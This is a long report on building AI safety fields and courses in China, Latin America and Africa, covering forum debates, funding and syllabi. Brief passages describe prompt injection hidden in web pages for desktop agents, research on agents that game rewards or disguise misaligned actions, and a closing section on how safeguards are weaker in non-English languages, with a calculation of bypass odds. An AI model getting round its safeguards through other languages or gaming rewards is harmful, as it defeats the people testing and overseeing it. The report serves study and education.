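He began by claiming that China had almost no AI safety field. The Chinese forums he had looked through, on EA, AI safety and the "rationality" movement associated with LessWrong, seemed to consist mostly of expatriates and people living abroad, who wrote mainly in English and repeated or translated Western ideas. He guessed that 10 to 20 people in China had jobs in AI safety, most of them foreigners and members of EA, and that fewer than ten did technical alignment research. EA members had been trying to build a field for more than five years, and he expected that another five years of the same approach would not produce one.

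His second premise was that appeals to altruism put Chinese people off. He called EA a "toxic brand" and thought the problem was the idea of altruism itself, so a better translation or a different spokesman would not help. He said people looked down on volunteering, because anyone whose time was worth something would charge for it, and thought it childish to go to university to change the world.

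AI risk did not meet the same resistance. When he raised it with colleagues, they did not deny it or laugh. They usually found it interesting, said they would consider moving to a company that paid them well to work on it, and went back to what they were doing. He concluded that EA was making an acceptable subject look strange.

He proposed paying researchers generously to work on something easy to recognise as science, such as interpretability, and letting them tell their friends. He expected high salaries to give the subject prestige. Officials listen to respected scientists, so he thought the research field would eventually influence policy. He also thought ten graduates doing technical work in Shanghai would achieve more than ten expatriates doing outreach in Beijing. The one Chinese technical group he knew of relied on its founder's own money.

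The cost would have been modest by the standards of AI safety funding. He estimated that a competent graduate earned about $30,000 a year, and the best graduates of top universities more than $100,000. At the lower figure, the three-year grant that BlueDot received in 2025 would have paid about 285 people for three years if spent entirely on salaries.

The case for paid jobs is stronger than the case against altruism, and does not depend on it. EffiSciences also found that students drifted away when there were no internships, and nobody in its country blamed a dislike of volunteering. The EA Forum contributor who wanted AGISF translated first had already made a simpler case for dropping EA, which is that students can understand the risk without it. Lao Mein's sweeping claim about Chinese attitudes was the least necessary part of his argument and drew the most objections.

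### What his readers answered

One reader complained that Lao Mein had given almost no evidence, not even a link to a Chinese newspaper. Lao Mein was reporting his own conversations and what he had seen on forums, which is worth hearing but cannot establish what China's 1.4 billion people think. He later promised a post on EA and altruism with many citations.

Someone who had not lived in China since 2015 raised a more detailed objection, saying they knew many young people there who cared about equality and altruism. The magazine Sanlian Life Week had interviewed this person about AI safety, and the article drew over 100,000 views on WeChat and only favourable comments. Some readers then got in touch out of interest in EA or AI safety. The favourable comments support Lao Mein's claim that AI risk does not seem strange in China. The messages are evidence against his view of EA, although a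 few people could be enthusiastic about it even if most dislike it.

He was also wrong to expect that Chinese readers would find Eliezer Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction unbearable. He had begged people never to translate it, though it drew many English speakers to LessWrong. Another commenter replied that a translation already existed and had good reviews.

Others accepted that Chinese people were wary of altruism but explained it differently. One cited a 2006 case in Nanjing in which a man took an injured woman to hospital and a court made him pay her medical bills, reasoning that he would not have helped unless he felt guilty. People who remember that case may avoid helping strangers for fear of being sued. Another suggested that many families remember being cheated by people who claimed to be morally superior. If so, they might not mind generosity from people who did not boast about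 it, and EA could change its tone rather than disappear.

One commenter thought the language barrier explained nearly all the inactivity, and that Chinese audiences would be about as receptive as Western ones once somebody presented the arguments well. Lao Mein answered that no sensible politician would trust a ten-minute talk over his own experts. Both have a point, though the language barrier better explains inactivity among students and officials than among researchers, who already read English papers.

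The same commenter called some of the claims about national character "Orientalist", meaning that they treated China as exotic and its people as all thinking alike. Lao Mein had argued that China's "Century of Humiliation", its long period of defeat by foreign powers, meant it would never accept second place in AI. The commenter suggested American technology restrictions as a more immediate reason for distrust. Someone who had lived in Russia then defended Lao Mein, having seen the same attitudes under Vladimir Putin. But if Russians react the same way, the cause is more likely to be rivalry with the United States, or how such governments work, than anything peculiar to Chinese culture.

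### The field that did appear

Lao Mein guessed that there would be fewer than ten researchers by 2028, but the number had exceeded his forecast within about a year. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most capable systems, and identified 11 groups that had written a substantial portion of them. If each group had only three researchers, that would be 33 people.

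The two counts cover slightly different work. Concordia's includes papers that Lao Mein might not have called alignment, such as those on unlearning (making a model forget dangerous knowledge) and on misuse in biology and chemistry. But it also includes tests of whether models seek power or show self-awareness, subjects that come directly from the argument about loss of control. Concordia has an interest in showing that the field is growing, though anyone can look up the papers.

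Leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris summit of February 2025. *AI Safety in China #19* (Concordia AI, 2025) reports that it was presented as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its emergence a pivotal moment for the governance of advanced AI in China. By October 2026, Concordia AI was reporting on a new safety department at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and on how the developer DeepSeek tries to stop its agents from gaming their rewards.

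Jobs like those are close to what Lao Mein recommended, so his recommendation has held up better than his forecast. But he had made the forecast on the condition that people carried on as before, and they did not. It is less clear that the field grew because it separated from EA. Chinese models became much more capable in these years, and companies had to assess their chatbots before registering them with the government, so they would have needed safety staff regardless of how people viewed EA.

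Concordia's history also complicates his view. He had dismissed it as only doing field-building, but by the time of The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with Tse, its staff had done technical work that others could use, evaluating more than 20 models across seven areas of risk.

Research has increased, but progress has not been steady on every risk. In May 2026, Concordia found from its monitoring of leading models that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating.

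### Balancing development and safety

Officials in China usually speak of balancing, or coordinating, development and *anquan*, a word that covers both safety and security. In this phrasing, safety is a condition of continued progress, not a reason to stop. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Premier Li Qiang used the phrase at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai and added that humanity should always control AI. China's ambassador to the United States, Xie Feng, later made the same point by recommending checking a car's brakes before setting off.

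English introductions often begin with the possibility that developers will build something they cannot control, which leaves students wondering why anyone would build it. The official Chinese formula starts from the decision to build, so the question becomes what has to be true for that to go well. A teacher can cover reward misspecification equally well with either starting point, but in a class that starts from the official formula, it is more awkward to ask whether to build such systems at all.

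Chinese scientists began discussing extreme risks from AI before their government said much about them. Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen published an article on AGI in 2021, and some prominent Chinese researchers signed the one-sentence international statement on the risk of extinction from AI in 2023. An editorial in a Chinese computing journal, *亦正亦邪大模型* (roughly "Large models, both good and evil", 2024), cites that statement in introducing a special issue on large models. It opens by calling these models a new source of "new quality productive forces", the Communist Party's term for growth driven by technology, before turning to their unprecedented risks.

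This lets a course start from a domestic source. A teacher in Wuhan, for example, could write Li's sentence about human control on the board and ask what people would need to switch off a system running a power grid. They would need to notice that something was wrong, have the authority to act, and have a switch the system could not bypass. The discussion would introduce loss of control without mentioning Nick Bostrom or EA.

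Introductory courses could use recent Chinese government warnings about AI agents as teaching material. Early in 2026 many people in China were using OpenClaw, software that lets an AI agent carry out tasks on a computer, and running it became known as raising lobsters. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the national cybersecurity response team warned in March that web pages could hide instructions for these agents, and that the agents could misunderstand what their users wanted. A week later the Ministry of State Security issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which passed a million views on the social network RedNote.

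No reading group in China is known to have reached an audience close to that size. The official warnings deal mostly with security and misinformation, but the example of an agent that has its owner's passwords and misunderstands its owner is a good introduction to alignment. A more advanced class could use Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), which describes a wave of Chinese research on agents that put finishing a task ahead of safety or disguised misaligned actions as legitimate.

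Official vocabulary also has drawbacks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. The *Digital Rights Report* (2026) from the organisation Human Rights in China (HRIC) cites research showing that political requirements have increasingly entered China's technical standards for generative AI. A model that refuses to discuss a banned subject may count as safer under such standards, although the refusal doesn't affect whether people could shut it down.

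When alignment researchers ask whether an AI system is "controllable", they want to know whether anyone can correct it. Citizens may also want to know who gets to correct it. A course in Beijing can discuss the researchers' question freely. BlueDot's *AGI Strategy* treats authoritarianism as a pathway to harm in its own right, which would be much harder to teach there.

An official statement about human control also doesn't establish how much officials worry about losing it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but made it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Attention has since grown. In September 2026, Concordia reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks, and that the national standards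 body had issued a third version of its safety framework.

### A dialogue with two names

The 2026 talks between China and the United States show how much word choice can matter. The two governments held one formal meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and agreed later that year that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. They did not formally discuss AI risks again until Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new dialogue.

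Just before Trump and Xi's September summit in Washington, the state news agency Xinhua was still calling the talks "dialogues on AI related issues", a phrase in the headline of China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also claimed both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A few days later, however, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, still called it the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

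In most writing on AI risk, superintelligence means a system far more capable than people at nearly everything, but the Trump administration uses the term for AI in general. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a story from the US government broadcaster VOA, calls Hugging Face an "SI platform" and explains that super intelligence is commonly known as artificial intelligence.

A student who learned the word from an English course could easily conclude that the two governments were negotiating about machines that do not exist yet. Experts described much more immediate incidents to VOA, such as an agent breaking into websites in the other country or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The American usage also leaves teachers without a distinct word for a system that would surpass people. The Chinese name is easier to understand but just as broad. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University,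 for instance, wanted the two countries to discuss deepfakes and employment as well as loss of control.

The agenda is more informative than either name. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, suggested protocols for uncontrollable autonomous agents and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Both are close to the central topics of an introductory AI risk course. Sun's colleague Xiao Qian proposed that the two sides also hold a dialogue on terminology, which is evidently needed.

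The split remained when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as reporting an agreement that humans should take part in any military decision made by "SI". Xinhua reported that Xi called for cooperation against the risks of "AI". The two accounts also differ in scope. Bessent described a limit on military uses. In the Chinese account, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives more fully, Xi wanted AI always to remain under human control, with no mention of the military.

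According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a brief secondary report, Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The White House had promised a session of the new dialogue by November, but there seem to be no reports of a separate session taking place.

Xi's sentence is more useful to a teacher in China than the American label because it names the outcome that a course on AI risk is about, in words that students will already have seen in the news. It leaves out how people might lose control, so the course still has to cover that.

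### The suspicion that safety talk is meant to hold China back

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. A Chinese engineer who read about the restrictions and then heard a foreign speaker recommend slowing AI down could reasonably wonder whether the two were connected.

The suspicion can arise without a conspiracy, because the United States is ahead in AI and has the most to gain from an agreement that keeps every country where it is. It also controls many of the chips that a competitor needs. Even a sincere American who asks both countries to pause is asking China to accept second place, at least for a while. Lao Mein imagined a Chinese scientist trying to explain to a friend in the Politburo that well-meaning Americans wanted a treaty limiting AI while their government was doing its best to cripple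 China's AI.

Some officials think this way. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025) describes an official essay that accuses advanced nations of seeking to "maliciously block latecomers" and also lists growing technological risks. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a former American official recalls that Beijing at first responded coolly to the Biden administration's proposal for AI talks, partly because of export controls. After the Geneva meeting, Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) had a friendly headline, but experts in the article blamed "US hegemony" for undermining cooperation.

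Chinese specialists have taken the risks seriously despite suspicion of American motives. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) collects several examples. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted cooperation on loss of control in autonomous systems and on reporting incidents, but insisted that China would not accept rules defined by the United States alone. She also warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open models and scientific exchange. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential foreign policy institute, warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and argued that only China and the United States together could lead the world towards a way of governing it.

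These writers separate a warning's motive from its truth, which the suspicion tends to merge. An American may exaggerate a danger to protect American companies even if the danger is real. A Chinese system that escaped its developers' control would do much of its damage in China, whatever a foreigner's motive for warning about it. One of Lao Mein's readers made a more cynical case for agreement, arguing that Beijing already regarded AI as a possible threat to stability and so might accept limits that also bound the United States, without believing that AI could wipe out humanity.

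A course can easily take the suspicion seriously by using Chinese experiments on Chinese models, leaving out the defence of export controls, and giving students a session to argue about who benefits from a pause. This will be harder if the course's funding and reading list both come from an American or British movement, because students will have a concrete reason to doubt its independence. That is a better argument for keeping EA out of a Chinese course than the claim that Chinese people dislike altruism, since it would apply even to students who volunteer regularly.

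## Courses in Latin America, Africa and South Asia, and the charge that the English framing is partial

### What the critics object to

Chinese suspicion of AI safety has a lot to do with China's competition with the United States to build the best systems. Most countries in Latin America and Africa are not competing, and critics there complain instead that a course which begins with superintelligence takes the standpoint of the countries that build AI. A student in Kampala is more likely to encounter AI as a police camera, a foreign company's software or a poorly paid job labelling data, and could finish such a course without hearing about any of these.

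*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) makes the argument in detail, starting from the premise that AI can do more harm where people are already vulnerable and institutions are weak. Ugandan police, for example, claimed that facial recognition cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists worry about how a government with a poor human rights record will use the cameras. African countries also depend heavily on American and Chinese companies for AI, which leaves their regulators supervising foreign-owned systems. Huawei alone planned to spend $430 million on data centres on the continent.

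The argument also holds that influential governments increasingly concentrate on the technical side of safety, so they may overlook lost jobs and other social effects, and that few Africans are in a position to correct them. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025), a summary of the same argument, adds that the continent had no research institute or policy centre dedicated to AI safety. In a keynote reported by TechAfrica News (2025), Chinasa Okolo, who founded the research organisation Technecultura, called for tests of AI systems in many languages, investment in regional infrastructure and a public say in how countries govern AI.

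Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the AI safety movement to a group of ideologies, including effective altruism and longtermism, that they regard as heirs to eugenics. *Whose Safety?* (2026) builds on their work to argue that the movement counts a harm as catastrophic only when it threatens humanity as a whole or kills on a huge scale, so harms to one group, such as Black people, do not qualify. Most safety frameworks that leading AI companies publish reflect this standard. NVIDIA's is an exception because it requires an ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale".

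The history of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true, and a eugenicist could be right about what a badly trained machine would do. But the point about the line is good. If a company promises to act only on risks that could kill more than 1,000 people, a welfare system that wrongly cuts off 50,000 families will never trigger that promise. Students who learn about AI risk mainly from such frameworks should at least know that someone chose where to draw the line.

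### Why a country without AI developers might still care

One of the fullest replies also comes from Africa. Cecil Abungu coordinates ILINA, a Kenyan programme that trains young African researchers. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) describes six harms that much more capable systems could do to poorer countries. The first is economic. Many of these countries sell cheap labour, including IT services and telemarketing, to companies in richer ones. If those companies can automate the work, they have less reason to send it abroad, and the poorer countries lose their main advantage in trade.

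Four of the other harms are deadlier wars, longer-lasting dictatorships, large-scale manipulation and the further spread of Western culture at the expense of others. The last is loss of control, where the paper's argument is much the same as AGISF's. Abungu and his co-authors add that mass death would be especially unjust in countries that gained little from the technology. They also observe that many ethnic communities in the Global South have traditions of caring for future generations, so a teacher can explain why extinction would be bad without relying on longtermism.

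This is a much better introduction for a class in Nairobi than one that begins with a race between laboratories in California. However, the first five harms can occur without any loss of control. For the sixth, the paper relies on English-language sources that AGISF students would recognise, so it offers no new evidence to someone who doubts them.

A student who accepts the risk may still wonder what Kenya could do about it. In an invented example of the difficulty, two developers each choose between working carefully and rushing. If both are careful, each earns 5. If only one rushes, it earns 7 and the careful one earns 1. If both rush, each earns 3. Each developer does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush. A typical lesson on AI races ends with the question of how the two could learn to trust each other.

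Some countries buy AI but build none. The calculation leaves them out, although they all suffer if a rushed system goes wrong. Suppose each can refuse to buy from a developer that rushes, and each refusal lowers that developer's payoff by 0.5. One refusal doesn't change the developers' choice, because rushing still yields 6.5 against 5, or 2.5 against 1. Five refusals lower the payoffs from rushing to 4.5 and 0.5, so both developers do better by being careful.

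Abungu and his co-authors recommend such coalitions, along with expert groups that advise governments on the most capable systems. They doubt that purely domestic rules would achieve much, since people can get round a national block and the data centres are often abroad. Their recommendation is sensible, but a developer might lose far less than 0.5 from real refusals, and countries that badly want cheap AI will be tempted to leave the coalition. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, an earlier paper by Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), also examines whether countries outside the race can affect it.

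The two sides are closer than this debate suggests. Abungu and Sumaya Nur Adan co-wrote both the paper on bystanders and, with 23 others, the African agenda, which includes existential risk in its definition of AI safety. ILINA's Grace Chege represented Africa at a Brookings (2025) webinar on AI safety and the "global majority". Most of these people want to consider more dangers while still including loss of control.

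Gebru and Torres claim that talk of extinction takes attention and money away from people whom AI is already harming. Evidence from African policy gives this claim little support. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of AI policy on the continent, found that economic development dominated everywhere, while the treatment of safety was uneven, fairly shallow and overwhelmingly about near-term problems. Concentrated power and dependence on foreign infrastructure were less visible. If anything is distracting African officials from the harms of surveillance, it is probably the hope of economic growth. The claim may be truer of universities, where students who spend 12 weeks on alignment have less time for other subjects.

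### Where the two concerns meet

In *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a Brazilian researcher surveys work in the region and looks for common ground. The survey relies on the idea of gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues proposed in 2025. On this view, people could lose control without a sudden takeover if companies, governments and cultural institutions gradually replaced them with AI, until human decisions had little effect on how these institutions ran.

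Latin Americans have long worried about something similar to gradual disempowerment, which they call dependency. Suppose a finance ministry uses a foreign AI system to find tax evaders and lays off its inspectors. After ten years, nobody there can check the system's results or do the job without it. A critic of dependency would object that a foreign company now runs part of the state, while an alignment researcher would object that people can no longer correct the system. Both could recommend that the ministry keep some inspectors, test the system regularly and practise working without it. This example would make a good lesson almost anywhere, although BlueDot's newest outline of *AGI Strategy* no longer lists gradual disempowerment.

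Most alignment courses already include a lesson on human feedback, which offers another connection. Developers pay people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Abungu and his co-authors note that evaluators sometimes approve of bad behaviour by mistake. A badly paid worker with 30 seconds for each answer will probably make that mistake more often and reward answers that only look right. The lesson could therefore cover both the worker's pay and the model's honesty.

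The remedies for dependence on foreign AI and for the risk of losing control of AI don't always match, though. LatamGPT, an open model coordinated by the Chilean centre CENIA, is meant to reduce the region's dependence on foreign AI and represent its languages better. The Brazilian survey found no systematic safety tests of it. Owning a model makes a country more independent but doesn't make the model easier to control, and a more capable national model would have the same dangers as foreign ones.

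### Buenos Aires: Spanish classrooms and English readings

The largest AI safety community in Latin America is the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), founded in 2024. Its introductory course, as described on its website, is mostly imported. Participants work through BlueDot's alignment course on their own for two or three hours a week and meet on Friday afternoons for two and a half hours. Nine sessions are for discussion and four are for a personal project with a mentor. Applicants need good English, even though the class meets in a Spanish-speaking city.

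BAISH says in *Help the Argentinian AI Safety community grow* that it has taught more than 80 people, in eight BlueDot cohorts and four earlier courses that resembled AGISF. It also says it was instrumental in placing at least five members, including some of its own directors, in full-time AI safety jobs, and that it helped 20 into outside fellowships and training programmes, eight of them into ML4Good. The employers it names include 80,000 Hours and Apart Research, both foreign, although some of these people may work from Argentina. It gives no comparison with people who applied and did not get in.

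BAISH wants to prepare Argentinians for useful jobs "be it locally or abroad", so it wouldn't count emigration as a failure. Two readers of the Brazilian survey also discussed whether to work locally or abroad. One, who had analysed options for people early in their careers in Chile, thought that most of the best opportunities were in the United States, China, Britain or the EU, and that people often preferred local projects without a strong case for them. Moving abroad may be good advice for one graduate, but if every graduate follows it, the next group in Santiago or Buenos Aires will have no experienced teachers.

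The University of Buenos Aires offers a course closer to the Turing Seminar. Its syllabus, *Fundamentos modernos de Artificial General Intelligence Safety* (Abriola, 2024), is in Spanish and covers neural networks, the orthogonality thesis, scalable oversight, interpretability and governance. It also covers the shutdown problem, which is how to design a system that neither resists being switched off nor tries to get itself switched off. All ten items on the reading list are English texts, including *Human Compatible* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and none is about Latin America.

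That is no loss for most of these topics, since a proof about reward functions is equally valid in Argentina, but it matters for governance. The syllabus includes using game theory to analyse races to the bottom. Such an analysis tends to leave out countries like Argentina, where the students live, though a teacher could add them in an afternoon.

Another project in the city, Boske's *Safe AI Buenos Aires Course*, used BlueDot's governance syllabus for one track and the *AI Safety Atlas* for the other. European law is useful to these students because, according to the Brazilian survey, nearly every AI bill in Latin America uses the EU's AI Act as its template. None of the bills has a provision on loss of control, but Brazil's PL 2338 has rules for general-purpose models and for reporting serious incidents, so a class could compare it with the EU act.

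People who want to study in Spanish now have some options outside universities. ENAIS, a European network, advertised an online AI Safety Collab course in Spanish for February and March 2026, open to Spanish speakers anywhere. Its facilitators were Angel Tenorio in Mexico and a colleague in Spain. It covered capabilities, risks, strategies and governance, the subjects of the first four chapters of the *Atlas*, so although the discussion was in Spanish, the content was probably much the same as in English.

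The colleague in Spain was apparently Osmani Redondo, who also introduced the community IA Safety at its first in-person event, organised with BlueDot. The community's name combines *IA*, the Spanish abbreviation for AI, with the English word "Safety". The event had talks by the head of AI Safety Barcelona and by a policy specialist at the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, which studies catastrophic risks. In *Starting a Spanish language AI safety newsletter* (2026), the newsletter's founder reports finding very little rigorous material in Spanish and no official translation of many basic texts.

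The directory *Comunidades & Organizaciones* lists AI Safety México as offering courses that adapt AI safety to local conditions and running a project that tracks Mexican AI regulation. The group also ran its part of a hackathon for the Global South in Mérida and Guadalajara at the same time, which took more work but reached people a single event would have missed. Its stated goal was to work on problems relevant to Mexico. The group doesn't seem to have published a syllabus, which would show how far its courses do the same.

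### The Condor camps in Brazil and South Africa

Latin America's best-funded programme was Condor Camp, which brought Brazilian university students together for a short residential course on existential risk. *AI Safety Camp South Africa*, a Condor Camp funding appeal, reports that the organisers had run three camps for Brazilians and an ML4Good camp for Latin Americans. The notice for the bootcamp that ML4Good and the Condor Initiative ran in Brazil also invited people from surrounding countries.

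Open Philanthropy first recommended $301,197 for Condor Camp. A second grant, recorded in Good Ventures' *Condor Camp Summer Program for Brazilian Students*, was for $652,465. The two grants total $953,662. The Brazilian survey gives Open Philanthropy's total spending on AI safety capacity in the region as roughly $800,000, which must be too low if it is meant to include Condor Camp.

The organisers reported that 4% of former participants had AI safety positions, 23% had done some research and 25% were working on building the community. In the latest group, 82% said they would have been unlikely or very unlikely to achieve something similar without the camp. Most programmes do not ask this question, but participants could only guess at the answer and probably liked the people asking. About 30% did not answer the follow-up survey.

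Two Condor Camp students went further, writing a handbook on interpretability and starting a class on it at the Getúlio Vargas Foundation (FGV) in Rio. The class could continue without the camp that inspired it, which has since wound down, as has the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City. According to the Brazilian survey, these closures are a sign of how thin the field is, with enough interest to start both programmes but not enough people or money to keep them going.

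Other Brazilian groups have continued, including local ones that formed after the ML4Good camp. AI Safety Brazil takes the middle position, covering everything from biased systems to catastrophic risk. In Rio, FGV held a one-day event called *AI Safety from the Global Majority*, which aimed to challenge "Western-centric assumptions". Participants examined particular AI technologies, identified the risks and discussed how to reduce them in local conditions. The event and the interpretability class at the same institution could give people very different ideas of what AI safety is.

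Condor took its camp to South Africa in November 2024, before closing. The camp had 24 participants and cost about $61,000, or roughly $2,540 each. The organisers had listed as one of their main risks that the camp wouldn't suit South African conditions, and planned to use local advisers and organisers. Afterwards, eight participants applied for entry-level positions and two reached the later stages. Six helped found the first AI safety groups at the universities of Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch.

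Between the surveys before and after the camp, the number of participants who saw their lack of knowledge as an obstacle fell from 15 to 8, but the number who worried about funding rose from 5 to 10. They now wanted to do the work but had apparently also learned that few people would pay them to do it in South Africa. The French bootcamps ran into the same problem, even though France is a richer country.

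Foreign money also affects how people see these courses. In Latin America nearly all of it comes from funders connected to EA. The Brazilian survey argues that this makes local institutions reasonably wary of seeming to serve someone else's agenda. BAISH lists $60,500 in grants from BlueDot, Coefficient Giving and two others. It says its funding so far has barely covered everyday costs and could not go towards salaries, so 16 volunteers run the hub and the directors have paid for part-time help with their own money.

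However, the grants are weak evidence that catastrophic risk displaces local concerns. Open Philanthropy funded Condor from a budget for global catastrophic risks. If Open Philanthropy had refused, the money would presumably have gone to another catastrophic-risk project elsewhere rather than to Brazilian data workers.

### Cape Town and ILINA

In the southern winter of 2025, AI Safety South Africa offered 12-week courses on alignment and on governance, online and in four cities, and a 10-week course on the economic impact of AI. The University of Cape Town held a very different month-long short course that winter with Rachel Adams, a lead author of the African agenda. Its topics included regulation in Africa, regional trade, gender, privacy, social justice and autonomous systems. The published list has no session on loss of control, although the one on autonomous systems could touch on it.

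The economics course suggests that AI Safety South Africa had also noticed the gap. The organisation arranged an evening on the African agenda itself as well. The invitation, *Reading Group & Discussion*, presents the evening as a response to "a common concern we've seen throughout our community". Participants read the paper in silence for 45 minutes and then discussed it for another 45. Bringing the criticism into the programme this way took only one evening, compared with 12 weeks for the alignment course.

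The group later moved into research. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes a three-month programme in Cape Town in which ten fellows studied cooperation in AI, with mentors from Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere. According to Manifund's *Fund a fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, each fellow cost around $20,500, nearly half for the stipend. That is about eight times the cost of a place at the South African camp, but the fellowship gives people a paid reason to stay in Africa for a few months and helps those who struggle to get visas for programmes elsewhere.

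ILINA has increasingly focused on catastrophic risk. In 2024 it invited African students and recent graduates to work on animal welfare and on catastrophic risks from AI and biology. Its fourth seminar deals only with AI and research skills (Abungu, *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus*). The seminar opens with a class on how computers work and another on deep learning, so students need no technical background. The third class covers whether the most advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, why that would be morally bad, and whether people exaggerate the danger.

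The other governance classes cover company policies, audits, computing power, access to information and legal liability. Abungu tells students he will refer mostly to the United States and the EU. His own paper on the Global South is only suggested reading in week three, while a paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues and a British government report are required.

The African course's design follows from its leader's argument, though it seems odd at first for someone who has written so much about African interests. If Kenya can do little within its borders to make advanced AI safe, a Kenyan who wants to influence the technology needs to understand the laws that bind its developers. The drawback is that students have to work out for themselves how to use this knowledge at home. ILINA leaves more of that to its research fellowship. Its list of questions for 2025 includes how to make governments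 in the Global South more concerned about existential risk, and what means of influence those governments have. ILINA encourages work on influential countries such as India as well as on Africa.

ILINA asked donors on Manifund to help it pay each junior fellow $12,000. It says it has a good record of getting Africans into AI risk work and into leading governance organisations, but gives no figures for this in its request.

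AI Safety Zambia teaches a broad audience rather than looking for future researchers. Its *Building AI safety capacity in Zambia through community* describes an introductory session for students, teachers, artists and software developers. The speaker explained deep learning from the beginning, and the organisers presented safety as a question about the AI people encounter in hospitals, banks, schools and farming. In South Asia, a teacher might start with caste. *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (2026) recommends checking AI models for bias wherever a society has long excluded some groups, and gives caste as an example. To cover the alignment argument as well, a teacher in India can use the *AI Safety Atlas*, as some Indian groups already do.

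### A course for reporters

The Pulitzer Center, an American organisation that supports journalism, teaches reporters about AI in Portuguese and Spanish. It has replaced both the readings and the framing, rebuilding the material around reporting from the region. Students learn about the workers who label data for AI companies and the automated systems that governments use in deciding who gets welfare.

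A reporter can investigate both subjects. If a system wrongly stops someone's benefits, the reporter can interview that person, request the contract and question an official, but there is nobody to interview yet about a future loss of control. Still, a journalist who knows only this course would be poorly prepared to cover the Hugging Face attack, in which AI agents did things that nobody had asked for. The telephone company's chatbot would be a good example for connecting the two subjects, because the same reporter could ask who chose to reward closed complaints and what the chatbot learned from that reward.

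| Course | Language | Main subject | Local material |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAISH, Buenos Aires | Requires good English | BlueDot's alignment course | Whatever participants choose for their projects |
| Abriola, University of Buenos Aires | Spanish syllabus, English readings | Alignment, control and governance | None on the reading list |
| Abungu, ILINA | English | AI governance, mainly American and European | A suggested paper on the Global South |
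| University of Cape Town short course | English | Ethics, regulation and social justice | Most of the listed topics |
| Pulitzer Center | Spanish and Portuguese | Reporting on AI | Regional journalism throughout |

No course in the table gives equal time to local harms and loss of control, but one planned at the University of Cape Town might. According to *About the Hub*, the university's new centre for African AI safety, peace and security intends to offer fourth-year students an interdisciplinary course on those subjects and a separate mathematical course on technical safety.

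### When safeguards are weaker in other languages

One technical problem is relevant to both sides of this argument. Developers train a model on examples of refusing dangerous requests, and much of this training is in English. The model also learns to understand other languages from ordinary text. If its understanding carries over to Portuguese better than its tendency to refuse does, it may answer a question in Portuguese that it would refuse in English. An alignment course would teach this as a failure of generalisation.

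Some invented numbers show why this matters to English speakers too. Suppose that a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests in English, 90% in Portuguese and 85% in the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians use online. Someone with a translation program can try all three. If the failures were independent, the chance that at least one attempt succeeded would be

1 − (0.98 × 0.90 × 0.85) ≈ 0.25

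or 25%, compared with 2% in English alone. Real failures overlap, so the figure would probably be lower, but it could not be below 15%, the failure rate for the weakest language. A developer that tests only in English would never see the problem.

The Brazilian survey describes this weakness as the main finding of research on the subject, especially for mixed languages and those with little text online. Fixes developed in English also often fail to carry over to other languages. Researchers at the Federal University of Goiás built MiJaBench, a set of hostile prompts in English and Portuguese that target different minority groups. They found that how often a model refused could change sharply when only the targeted group changed. Critics of the English framing worry about this kind of unequal treatment, and the researchers found it using technical AI safety methods.

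Governments have also tested safeguards together through an international network of AI safety institutes, whose members ran more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages. The Brazilian survey counts Kenya as the network's only member from the Global South. In these tests, the strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The size of the gap is hard to measure. A poor translation can make a dangerous prompt harmless, and a model may answer a dangerous question with nonsense, which a careless grader would record as a failure to refuse. Someone who speaks the language has to check both the prompt and the answer.

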